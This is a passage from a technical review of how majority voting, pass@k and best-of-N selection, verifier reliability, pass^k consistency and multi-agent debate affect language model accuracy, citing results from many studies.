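Voting lowers accuracy on most questions, but each can drop only a little because the model rarely answered it correctly anyway. Fewer questions improve, but they improve by more. In the real data, voting lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 112 questions. If those lost 10 points each on average, the other 86 must have gained an average of about 19 points each to produce the observed rise. The largest loss on a single question was 47 points, and the largest gain was 66.

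Voting lowered accuracy on so many questions largely because the models' accuracy was low. With many votes, voting hurts accuracy on a question only if the voted answer is usually wrong, so the share of questions it hurts can't be much higher than the vote's error rate. That rate was 63 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 69 percent for Llama-3-8B, only slightly above the shares of questions where voting lowered accuracy. If the voted answer is right 96 percent of the time, voting can lower accuracy on only about 4 percent of questions.

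The rise in the average is also not very reliable. The paper used 47 questions to form its hypotheses and held back the other 151 to test them. On those 151, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 31.8 percent both with and without voting, so its whole gain came from the 47, which happened to be easier. Llama-3-8B improved from 25.2 to 30.5 percent on the held-back questions, but it started at about the level of random guessing.

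### Agreement as a sign of correctness

An evaluator could avoid the losses by voting only where it helps. An oracle that picked the best number of votes for each question would have raised Qwen2.5-7B to 48.6 percent and Llama-3-8B to 44.0, although 4 to 5 points of that come from choosing and scoring on the same samples. Without the answer key, an evaluator can use agreement among the samples as a guide. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tests a rule that draws eight samples, accepts the leading answer if at least six agree on it, and otherwise takes a vote over 64. The rule used roughly a third fewer samples than always taking 64 votes but had about the same accuracy, at 36.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 31.2 for Llama-3-8B.

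The rule fails because agreement is a weak predictor of correctness on this test. The leading answer was right 28.6 percent of the time when at least three-quarters of Llama-3-8B's samples agreed, compared with 30.4 percent when fewer than half agreed.

Larger models can show the same problem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people in a graduate computer science course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models. In 77 percent of cases on GPQA Diamond, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less and were slightly more accurate. The course had not recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more, but the two models were equally accurate.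 GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode like Qwen3's, so concentrated errors are not unique to reasoning models.

Agreement is much more informative in contest mathematics, where the answer is not one of four options. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* tests three open reasoning models on 150 questions from contests held in 2025 and 2026. After taking a vote over 16 samples, the researchers drew eight more. All eight agreed with the vote in 48 percent of cases overall, but in only 8.2 percent of the cases where the vote was wrong. The vote was wrong 21.6 percent of the time overall, so it was wrong in about 4 percent of the cases where all eight agreed with it. By comparison, GPT-4.1's answers on GPQA Diamond were right only slightly more than half the time when its samples strongly agreed.

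### Weighting the votes

Althoubi tested whether voting improves when more reliable samples count for more, using seven ways of weighting votes by confidence. Six used one signal each, such as the length of the chain of thought or the probability of the answer tokens, and the seventh combined all six. Across eight configurations and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of tests.

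Weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5 percent of the time, so weighting had little room to improve accuracy. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3 percent of the time. The average gain from weighting was 0.6 points on the 90 AIME questions and 0.15 points on the 500 MATH-500 questions. The tests were too small to rule out gains of that size in any one combination.

Confidence signals that predict correctness can still fail in voting, because many of them mainly separate easy questions from hard ones. A vote has to separate right from wrong samples of the same question. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* measures how strongly Qwen2.5-7B preferred its chosen option letter over the next best. Across all questions, the model favoured its chosen letter by odds of more than 22,000 to one in 82.0 percent of right samples and 76.2 percent of wrong ones. Within individual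 questions, right samples were no more likely than wrong ones to pass that threshold. Even samples whose answers differed from the majority answer usually passed it. The chain of thought has apparently settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter.

Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, report better results from chain length alone. Wrong chains of thought tend to be longer, so their method gives shorter ones more weight. The weight starts as

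$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{\ell}}$$

where $\ell$ is the number of standard deviations by which a response is longer than average. A response one standard deviation shorter than average gets a weight of 0.73, and one that is longer by the same amount gets 0.27. Two short responses can therefore outvote five long ones, by 1.46 to 1.35. Before weighting the votes on each question, the method treats that question's majority answer as correct and adjusts the curve to fit, so it needs no answer key.

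Parascandolo and colleagues found that this weighting method consistently beat plain voting across 11 models and eight datasets. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Althoubi's null result, since a small gain that recurs across many datasets can be real even if no single comparison is significant. The method is weak on hard questions because when the majority is wrong, the adjustment learns from a wrong label. The weighting adds almost no time. In one set-up, generating four responses took an hour and weighting them took less than a millisecond.

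### Replacing the majority answer

On the 150 contest questions, majority-vote accuracy ranged from 69.6 percent for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B to 84.2 percent for Qwen3-30B. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43 percent of cases, so choosing better among those samples could correct less than half of the errors. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* therefore also tests methods that produce new answers.

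Each method makes eight further attempts and replaces the majority answer only if enough of them agree on a different answer. The table shows the net change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Agreement needed | More reasoning by the same model | Programs written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |
| 7 of 8 | 0 | +2.5 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | +1.7 |

Additional reasoning samples rarely changed the vote, as expected, since they came from the same distribution. Programs did better, perhaps because running code avoids some of the mistakes that a written solution would repeat. When at least six programs had to agree, they corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and made no correct votes wrong. However, this gain comes from few questions. At the strictest setting, programs changed the answers to only eight distinct questions.

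A stronger model's answers could raise a weaker model's accuracy considerably, but no combination was clearly more accurate than the stronger model alone. With a five-of-eight rule, answers from Qwen3-30B raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 14 percentage points, to 83.6 percent. A plain vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B answers scored 84.0 percent without using the weaker model's 16 samples.

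### Is voting obsolete?

Part of the case for calling majority voting obsolete is that it can use more tokens than a single answer with reasoning. In Althoubi's data, Qwen3-8B used an average of 5,251 tokens per MATH-500 answer with reasoning on and 1,200 with it off. A majority vote over eight answers without reasoning used about 9,600 tokens and scored 89.4 percent. A single answer with reasoning scored 94.8 percent with little more than half as many tokens.

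Voting can add little even when a model has room to improve. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy decoding with a majority vote for eight models on 200 radiology questions. For most models, the vote used 20 samples. Average accuracy rose from 79.3 to 80.0 percent, which removes only about 3 percent of the errors. A model's samples for the same question usually agreed, scoring 96.7 on a stability scale where 100 means full agreement. Repeated sampling may not supply a medical fact that the model lacks.

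Voting can also lower overall accuracy. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a vote over three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4 percent on a hard video test, while a single call scored 78.5 percent. On the questions it got wrong, the model often misread the video the same way in at least two runs, for example by counting one object twice because it appeared in two shots.

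*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which draws lessons from a mathematics competition for AI systems, estimates how much such repeated errors reduce the effective number of votes. If errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, $N$ samples count as $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ votes, so eight samples with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.6. The formula comes from the variance of an average and is only a loose guide to voting, where eight samples can be less accurate than one. The paper also rejects giving each voter a different problem-solving strategy as a remedy.

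In Althoubi's study, however, reasoning models gained substantially from voting on the harder tests. The four reasoning configurations averaged 74 percent accuracy per sample on AIME, and voting over eight samples scored 9.2 points higher than taking the first answer. On GPQA Diamond they averaged 62 percent and gained 5.3 points. The four configurations without reasoning had more room to improve but gained less, 4.7 points on AIME and 3.5 on GPQA Diamond. On AIME they were right only about a fifth of the time, so the right answer was often not the most common one.

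This evidence doesn't support abandoning voting for reasoning models in general, because much of the case against it comes from tests on which the models already scored above 95 percent. Room to improve isn't enough by itself, though, as the results on the radiology questions show. Voting helps most when a model is usually right and its occasional wrong answers differ from one another. Contest mathematics of moderate difficulty meets both conditions for the open reasoning models tested so far. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026 on a test where they still make many mistakes, such as Humanity's Last Exam, so it is unknown whether those models tend to repeat the same wrong answer or give different ones.

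## Counting any correct answer, and choosing among answers

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the $k$ sampled answers is correct, whereas a majority vote discards a correct answer whenever a wrong one is more common. The gap between pass@k and the accuracy of the answers a system submits shows how much accuracy the system would gain if it always picked a correct answer when the samples included one.

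### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw $k$ answers per question and see whether any is correct. This gives only a single yes or no for each question, so the score is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, reduced the noise by drawing 200 answers per question for values of $k$ up to 100. If $c$ of $n$ answers are correct, their estimate for that question is

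$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. Suppose 3 of 10 answers are correct and $k$ is 5. Ten answers form 252 groups of five, and 21 of them contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is $1-21/252 = 0.92$.

Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed share of correct answers into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives a biased estimate of pass@k. With the observed share of 0.3, the formula gives a pass@5 of 0.83. This is the true pass@5 if the true probability of a correct answer is 0.3. But over many sets of ten answers drawn with that probability, the formula's estimates average 0.76, while those from Chen and colleagues' estimator average 0.83.

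Using a benchmark's average accuracy in the same formula can give a much larger error. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes. The model's average accuracy with a single sample is 27 percent. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would solve 96 percent of them. The real figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

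The best temperature also depends on $k$, because higher temperatures produce more varied answers, which help when only one has to be correct. For one small version of OpenAI's programming model Codex, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as $k$ grows, pass@k approaches the share of questions the model has any chance of solving. With enough tries, a model that solves a question once in a thousand attempts gets the same credit as one that always solves it.

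### What guessing contributes

Pass@k is meant to show whether a model can produce a correct answer, but blind guessing inflates it on multiple-choice tests. The table shows how quickly the expected score from guessing grows with $k$.

| Answer format | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options (GPQA Diamond) | 25% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten options (MMLU-Pro) | 10% | 65% | 99.9% | 100% |
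| Integer from 0 to 999 (AIME) | 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 23% |

Real models favor some options over others. If a model can rule out one wrong option on a four-option question and guesses evenly among the other three, it has a 98 percent chance of giving the correct answer at least once in ten tries. Extra tries don't help a model that keeps choosing the same wrong option.

### A correct answer among 256

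Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, applied the metric to Llama-2-7B, a small open model that few people considered good at mathematics. After training it on about 7,500 questions with worked solutions, they sampled 256 answers to each GSM8K question at a temperature of 0.7. At least one answer was correct for 97.7 percent of the questions, but only 48.2 percent of all answers were correct. On 500 MATH problems, the corresponding figures were 72.0 and 7.9 percent.

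Li and colleagues concluded that the model could already do the mathematics and mainly lacked consistency. They note that training on far more questions raised single-answer accuracy on GSM8K to 82.6 percent, while accuracy with 256 attempts tended to level off. This fits their conclusion, but it is weak evidence on GSM8K because accuracy with 256 attempts could have risen by at most 2.3 points.

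The grader checked only the final number, so some of the credit may have gone to bad reasoning. Even if each sample has only a 1 percent chance of reaching the right number through flawed reasoning, at least one of 256 samples will do so with probability 0.92. The greedy answer to the GSM8K question about karate classes was correct despite flawed reasoning.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, checked for this by reading 105 chains of thought from a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that had ended in the answer GSM8K's key lists as correct. Of these, 96 were sound, six were flawed, and three came from a problem whose key was wrong. Even on problems that the model rarely got right, 11 of the 12 chains with a valid key were sound. So most answers marked correct on GSM8K probably reflect real solutions. But those 12 chains came from only four problems, and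 Llama-2-7B may have reached correct answers through flawed reasoning more often.

Pass@k credited a model for a wrong answer on the problem whose answer key was wrong. Llama-3-70B never gave the listed answer in 10,000 attempts, but the 8-billion-parameter model sometimes did.

Reading chains of thought by hand is slow, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes CoT-Pass@k, which counts a correct answer only if a language model also approves the reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether such judges detect errors. They changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions and left the final answer unchanged. Three judges accepted 93, 98 and 90 percent of the original solutions, and 93, 98 and 92 percent of the altered ones.

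Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also barely changed the judges' acceptance rates, and that is harder to excuse as a slip than one wrong number. Two of the judges became much stricter only when the final answer was wrong, which pass@k already checks. CoT-Pass@k averaged 19.7 points below pass@k on an older generation of models and only 4.1 points below on a newer one. The smaller gap may mean that newer models reason better, but verdicts from these judges can't establish that.

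Lucky answers are still a concern on harder tests. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) flags likely guesses on AIME 2025 by looking for chains of thought whose chance of success jumps suddenly near the end, and finds that such guesses can greatly inflate pass@k. Researchers still read the metric as a measure of reasoning. For example, *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) describes pass@k as a direct test of whether a correct reasoning path exists among a model's possible outputs, although it directly tests only whether a correct final answer exists among them.

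### How much a selector recovers

A system can turn pass@k into real accuracy only if it picks the correct answer without seeing the answer key. Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ answers, has a selector score each one, and returns the highest-scoring answer. The selector may be a model trained to predict which answers are good, a language model prompted to judge answers, a set of unit tests that run a program on known inputs, a proof checker, or a majority vote.

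The table compares three selectors. Codex-S is Codex with extra training on short functions, and SWE-bench Lite is a set of real bug reports and feature requests for software projects. The MATH row is from Iyengar, who reanalysed samples that Brown and colleagues released.

| Model, test and samples | One sample | Selector | Selected answer | Any correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-S, HumanEval, 100 | 37.7 | Highest average log-probability per token | 44.5 | 77.5 |
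| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH, 10,000 | 27 | Majority vote | about 43 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite, 250 | 15.9 | The benchmark's own tests | 56 | 56 |

Choosing among Codex-S's samples by token probability closed 17 percent of the gap between one sample and pass@100. Voting closed about 23 percent of the gap on MATH. The selector in the last row closed its whole gap, but only because it used the same tests that graded the result, so the 56 percent is a pass@250 score. A programmer with a new bug would not have those tests.

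Choosing among samples with a learned scoring model can improve on a single sample, but it still leaves most of the gap to an oracle, which picks a correct answer whenever there is one. Song and colleagues used scoring models to choose among eight answers from Llama-3-8B and beat GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K, but an oracle did far better. On MATH, Brown and colleagues tried a scoring model, a majority vote and a vote weighted by the model's scores. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9 to 98.4 percent, while the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

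Why more samples stop helping is easiest to see with a selector that simply accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose it accepts correct answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, and the system submits an accepted answer at random. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, Iyengar proves that the submitted answer is correct with probability

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right], \qquad a = \tau p, \quad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

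The bracket is the probability that the selector accepts at least one answer. The fraction $a/s$ is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and no number of samples can raise accuracy above it. The table applies $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$ to an easier and a harder question.

| | 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.30$, any correct | 30% | 83% | 99.9% | 100% |
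| $p = 0.30$, selected | 27% | 61% | 66% | 66% |
| $p = 0.01$, any correct | 1% | 5% | 18% | 100% |
| $p = 0.01$, selected | 0.9% | 3% | 4% | 4% |

On the harder question, unlimited sampling is certain to produce a correct answer, but the selector accepts 22 wrong answers for every correct one. Questions like this account for most of the growth in pass@k at large $k$.

A proof checker raises this limit to 100 percent. Lean, the program Brown and colleagues used, checks every step of a formal proof and accepts no invalid proofs, so $f = 0$. The limit stays at 100 percent even if Lean sometimes runs out of time on a valid proof. A real system can then achieve pass@N as its accuracy, provided that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

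Unit tests are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. A wrong program can pass such a test by luck if it gets enough tries. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

Language-model judges can be much worse. In Iyengar's analysis of MATH-500, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1 percent of correct answers and 50.7 percent of wrong ones. If those averages applied to a question with $p = 0.3$, the limit would be 44 percent. Taking the majority of nine judge calls raised the two rates to 95.5 and 53.4 percent, which helped little. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, with a third of the wrong answers accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, however, nine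 calls did better than one by 4.8 points with 64 samples.

The best selector also varies by test. A combined score from many judges and scoring models picked correct MATH-500 answers 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for the judges alone. On GPQA, the combined score picked correct answers about 43 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 percent for a single judge call.

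### When more samples do harm

Extra samples never lower accuracy on a question under the accept-or-reject rule. They can lower it when the system returns the highest-scoring answer, because a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong answer that the selector scores very highly.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and score 7. Of the wrong answers, one in twenty is persuasive enough to score 9, and the rest score 3. Best-of-N is correct if the N sampled answers include at least one correct answer and no persuasive wrong one, which has probability $0.975^N - 0.475^N$.

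| Samples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N accuracy | 50% | 73% | 86% | 67% | 20% |
| At least one correct | 50% | 75% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

An evaluator who stopped at five samples would report a 36-point gain from this selector, but at 64 samples it scores much lower than a single random answer.

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, derive the same pattern in a simplified mathematical model. As the number of samples grows, error keeps falling if the selector's preferences are close to the truth, but falls and then rises if they are far from it. They also found an optimal number of samples in experiments on GSM8K, with one language model answering and another scoring.

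Extra samples can also do harm when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed HumanEval's tests, then checked it with a much larger set of hidden tests. A correct program earned 1 point, and one that passed only the original tests lost between 0 and 8 points. With any realistic penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models with a high penalty it was zero. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

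Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had more false positives. Iyengar reports the opposite and presents it as a replication, but the two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, which ranged from 1.5 percent for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the strong model is right 90 percent of the time, the weak one is right 10 percent of the time, and all correct programs pass. Then 3 percent of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 12 percent of the weak model's. Stroebl and colleagues' measure is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a program that has passed.

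Even a fairly good selector can lower accuracy when it has only one answer to judge. Iyengar found that when an agent made one attempt per issue on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software tasks, filtering its fixes through a language-model judge lowered its success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 percent. The judge rejected some correct fixes, and the agent had no second attempt to submit instead.

### Being right on every try

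Someone who relies on a system daily may care less about whether it can succeed once than about whether it ever fails. The opposite of pass@k is the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed, usually written pass^k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) traces it to τ-bench, a test for AI agents. If attempts are independent, it equals $p^k$. For $p = 0.9$:

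| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct | 90% | 99% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| All correct | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% | 35% |

The probability that $k$ sampled answers are all correct can be estimated from $n$ samples, $c$ of them correct, as the fraction of groups of $k$ samples that contain only correct answers, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With 9 of 10 correct and $k = 4$, that is $126/210 = 0.60$. Raising the observed accuracy of 0.9 to the fourth power gives 0.66, and this method's estimates are too high on average. The metric also magnifies errors in $p$, the probability that a single answer is correct. If $p$ is between 0.87 and 0.93, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is between 25 and 48 percent.

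Two models with the same single-sample accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. A model that always answers the same 90 percent of questions correctly and always misses the rest scores 90 percent on both pass@4 and pass^4. A model with a 90 percent chance of answering each question correctly scores almost 100 percent on pass@4 and 66 percent on pass^4. A user could learn to avoid the kinds of questions the first model gets wrong, but the second might fail on any question. To show such differences, *Beyond Pass@k* recommends reporting the share of questions that a model solves with at least a given probability, for a range of probabilities.

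Kelly and colleagues built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this kind of consistency, with questions such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models scored 96 to 98 percent on single tries, but 80.5 to 92.4 percent, with an average of 85.8, when they had to succeed every time. Consistency fell this far because the failures were spread over many question families. If a model has a 97 percent chance of success on each of four independent tries, it succeeds on all four only 89 percent of the time. If the failures had all come from the same 3 percent of families, the consistency score would have stayed near 97 percent.

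The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 7.6 points for the most reliable of the 18 models and 80.1 points for the least reliable. Visual perception errors accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual perception than on text.

These figures probably overstate how often the models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, all from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, had got it wrong at least once in four tries. A random set of equally easy questions would likely show a smaller gap.

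## Debate and other multi-agent setups

Multi-agent setups put earlier answers into new prompts so that the model can revise them, whereas voting and best-of-N sampling use each answer as the model first wrote it. The agents are usually copies of one model that differ only in their prompts or in the random choice of tokens. Revision can produce an answer that none of the original samples contained, which voting cannot do, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

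### The procedures step by step

In a standard debate:

1. Each agent answers the question independently.
2. Each agent gets the question again, together with its own response and those of the other agents, and writes an updated response.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The program takes a majority vote over the latest answers.

Some versions replace the vote with a judge or continue until the agents agree. In an adversarial version, one agent defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides.

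If the first answers count as a round, a debate with three agents and two rounds takes six model calls, three for the first answers and three for revisions. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, use six calls as their standard budget. Other researchers don't count the first answers as a round, so what they call a two-round debate with three agents takes nine calls.

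A debate with three agents and two rounds takes six calls, the same as a vote over six samples, but it has much more input text to process. Suppose the question has 100 tokens and each response has 500. Both methods generate 3,000 tokens. The vote's six prompts contain 600 tokens in total. The debate's prompts contain 300 tokens in the first round and 4,800 in the second, because each second-round prompt includes the question and all three responses. With $n$ agents, each round of revision has $n$ prompts with $n$ responses in each, so the input grows with the square of the number of agents.

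Mixture-of-agents arranges model calls in layers. In the first layer, several model instances, called proposers, answer the question independently. In each middle layer, every proposer reads all the responses from the previous layer and combines them into a new one. In the last layer, a single aggregator reads the latest responses and writes the final answer. With $m$ proposers and $l$ layers this takes $m(l-1)+1$ calls, or 16 for five proposers and four layers. The aggregator doesn't count votes, so it can return an answer that only one proposer gave. Prompts stay about the same length from layer to layer, whereas debate prompts usually grow because they include the earlier rounds.

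Self-refinement is the one-agent counterpart. The model answers, criticises its answer and then rewrites it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, write one cycle as

$$y^{(0)} \sim p(y \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, y^{(0)}), \qquad y^{(1)} \sim p(y \mid x, y^{(0)}, z)$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ is the criticism and $y^{(1)}$ is the revised answer. The model never sees a second independent attempt, so no disagreement can alert it to a mistake.

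### The first claims for debate

Du, Li and colleagues introduced this form of debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). They used three agents and two rounds, and reported higher accuracy than a single copy of the same model achieved. They also reported a gain over majority voting, as did several later groups.

Accounts of their single-copy baseline differ. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) describes it as chain of thought, while Zhang and colleagues write that the original study made no comparison with chain of thought. The two papers may define the term differently. Zhang and colleagues use it for an explicit instruction to think step by step, but a model can write out its steps without being told to.

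Debate's reported gain over voting may depend on how answers are extracted. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) scored Qwen2.5-7B on 300 GSM8K questions, once using the answer extraction from the original debate study and once telling the model to end each response with its answer in a fixed format.

| Procedure | Original extraction | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 66.2 | 87.1 |
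| Vote over five responses | 67.0 | 94.0 |
| Debate among five agents | 75.3 | 88.7 |

Debate scored 8 points higher than voting with the original answer extraction and 5 points lower with the fixed format. A revision gives the model another chance to state its answer in a form the parser recognises, which may explain debate's lead under the original, weaker parser. This test shows that a parser can produce such a gain, but not that it produced the gains in the original experiments, which used a different model.

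### Separating the vote from the debate

When a debate ends in a vote, either the debate or the vote could be responsible for the gain over a single answer. Choi and colleagues compared a vote on the agents' first answers, before any exchange, with a vote after the debate. They used five agents and seven sets of 100 to 300 questions each: arithmetic, GSM8K, two MMLU subjects, two tests of common sense, and a test of choosing the better of two chatbot replies. The table shows average accuracy when every agent read all the other agents' answers.

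| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote before any debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Vote after 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Vote after 3 rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Vote after 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Voting on the agents' first answers raised accuracy by more than the full debate did, because accuracy fell as the debate went on. Choi and colleagues count rounds from the first exchange, so a two-round debate took 15 calls. It still scored lower than the vote, which took five. Debates in which agents read only some of the others' responses, or in which a central agent combined the responses, did no better on average than the vote. With three GPT-4 agents and one or two rounds, debate and voting differed by at most one point on each of four tests.

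Qwen2.5-7B's lower overall score with debate than with majority voting came entirely from the two tests with numerical answers. Voting scored 99 percent on arithmetic and 94 percent on GSM8K, compared with 76 and 88.7 percent after two rounds of debate. On the five multiple-choice tests, debate averaged 70.3 percent and voting 69.1 percent. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse with debate even on those five, averaging 64.7 percent compared with 66.1 percent with voting.

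Missing answers may explain part of the numerical loss. Choi and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens, and a response that discusses other agents' calculations can reach the cap before giving a result. Counting the responses without a final answer would show how much of the loss is due to the cap.

### Why exchanging answers may not help

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model of an agent's belief. In the model, the agent assigns a weight to each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After reading the other responses, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer.

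Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It then reads five answers, including its own, from agents with the same belief. If all five are right, its belief rises to (3 + 5)/10 = 0.8. If only one is, it falls to 0.4. On average three are right, which gives 6/10, the belief it started with. In general, if the total weight is $S$ and each of $n$ answers is right with probability $p$, the expected new belief is

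$$\frac{pS + np}{S+n} = p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. In this model, debate corrects some agents and misleads others, and the two effects cancel on average.

A vote after the debate can still be less accurate than a vote before it. In the example, with two possible answers, a vote over the five first answers is right 68.3 percent of the time. After one exchange, all five agents hold the same updated belief, and a new vote is right 66.7 percent of the time. The average belief is still 0.6, but when the first round goes badly, the exchange shifts every agent toward the wrong answer.

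The result needs two assumptions. The first is that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but can fail when each reads only its neighbours. Choi and colleagues show that when fully connected agents have different beliefs, the group's pooled belief can still be a martingale if every agent has the same total weight.

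The second assumption, that every answer counts as one unit of evidence whatever reasoning supports it, matters more. Real agents also read the reasoning, and if they can tell a sound argument from a flawed one, right answers should persuade them more often than wrong ones.

One exchange that Zhang and colleagues reproduce gives some reason for doubt. Asked what someone having fun feels, two agents chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading one another's responses, all three switched, so the majority changed from "pleasure" to "laughter". In their explanations, the agents mostly noted that another agent had answered differently. This is a single hand-picked case with two nearly equivalent answers, but it shows how agents can change their answers just because another agent disagrees.

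As evidence for the martingale model, Choi and colleagues show that agents' average accuracy barely changed between rounds 1 and 5 on most tests. However, their round 1 comes after the first exchange, so this comparison leaves out any change during that exchange. Qwen2.5-7B's single responses were 81.4 percent accurate on arithmetic, but its agents averaged 54.0 percent in round 1. On GSM8K, the figures were 87.1 and 77.4 percent. Average accuracy should not fall under a martingale, so the model fits the multiple-choice tests much better than the numerical ones.

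### What could make debate better than a vote

Debate needs some bias towards right answers to raise average accuracy. Choi and colleagues tested a perfect bias by using the answer key to stop any agent from changing a right answer. After five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.9 percent. They also tried two rules that don't need the key. An agent either keeps its answer if it matches the previous majority, or adopts the majority answer 30 percent of the time. Each rule raised the accuracy of two-round debate from about 73 to 76 percent, still slightly below the 76.9 percent from a single vote without debate.

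Other researchers have looked for a bias toward right answers that would be available when the system is in use. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that letting agents report their confidence makes average belief in the right answer drift upward if agents tend to be more confident when they are right. It also proposes more varied first answers, which raise the initial chance of success but don't bias the later exchange toward the right answer. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to criticise what they read, and shows that average belief in the right answer rises if those criticisms favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate beats majority voting. The two theorems are compatible because they make different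 assumptions about what agents learn from one another.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the gain over an initial vote into parts that an evaluator can measure:

$$\text{gain} = h\,r + m\,s - v\,d$$

Here $v$ is the share of questions where the initial vote is right, $h$ the share where it is wrong but at least one agent is right, and $m$ the share where no agent is right. Debate changes a right vote to a wrong one with probability $d$. It leads to the right answer with probability $r$ when the vote was wrong but at least one agent was right, and with probability $s$ when no agent was right.

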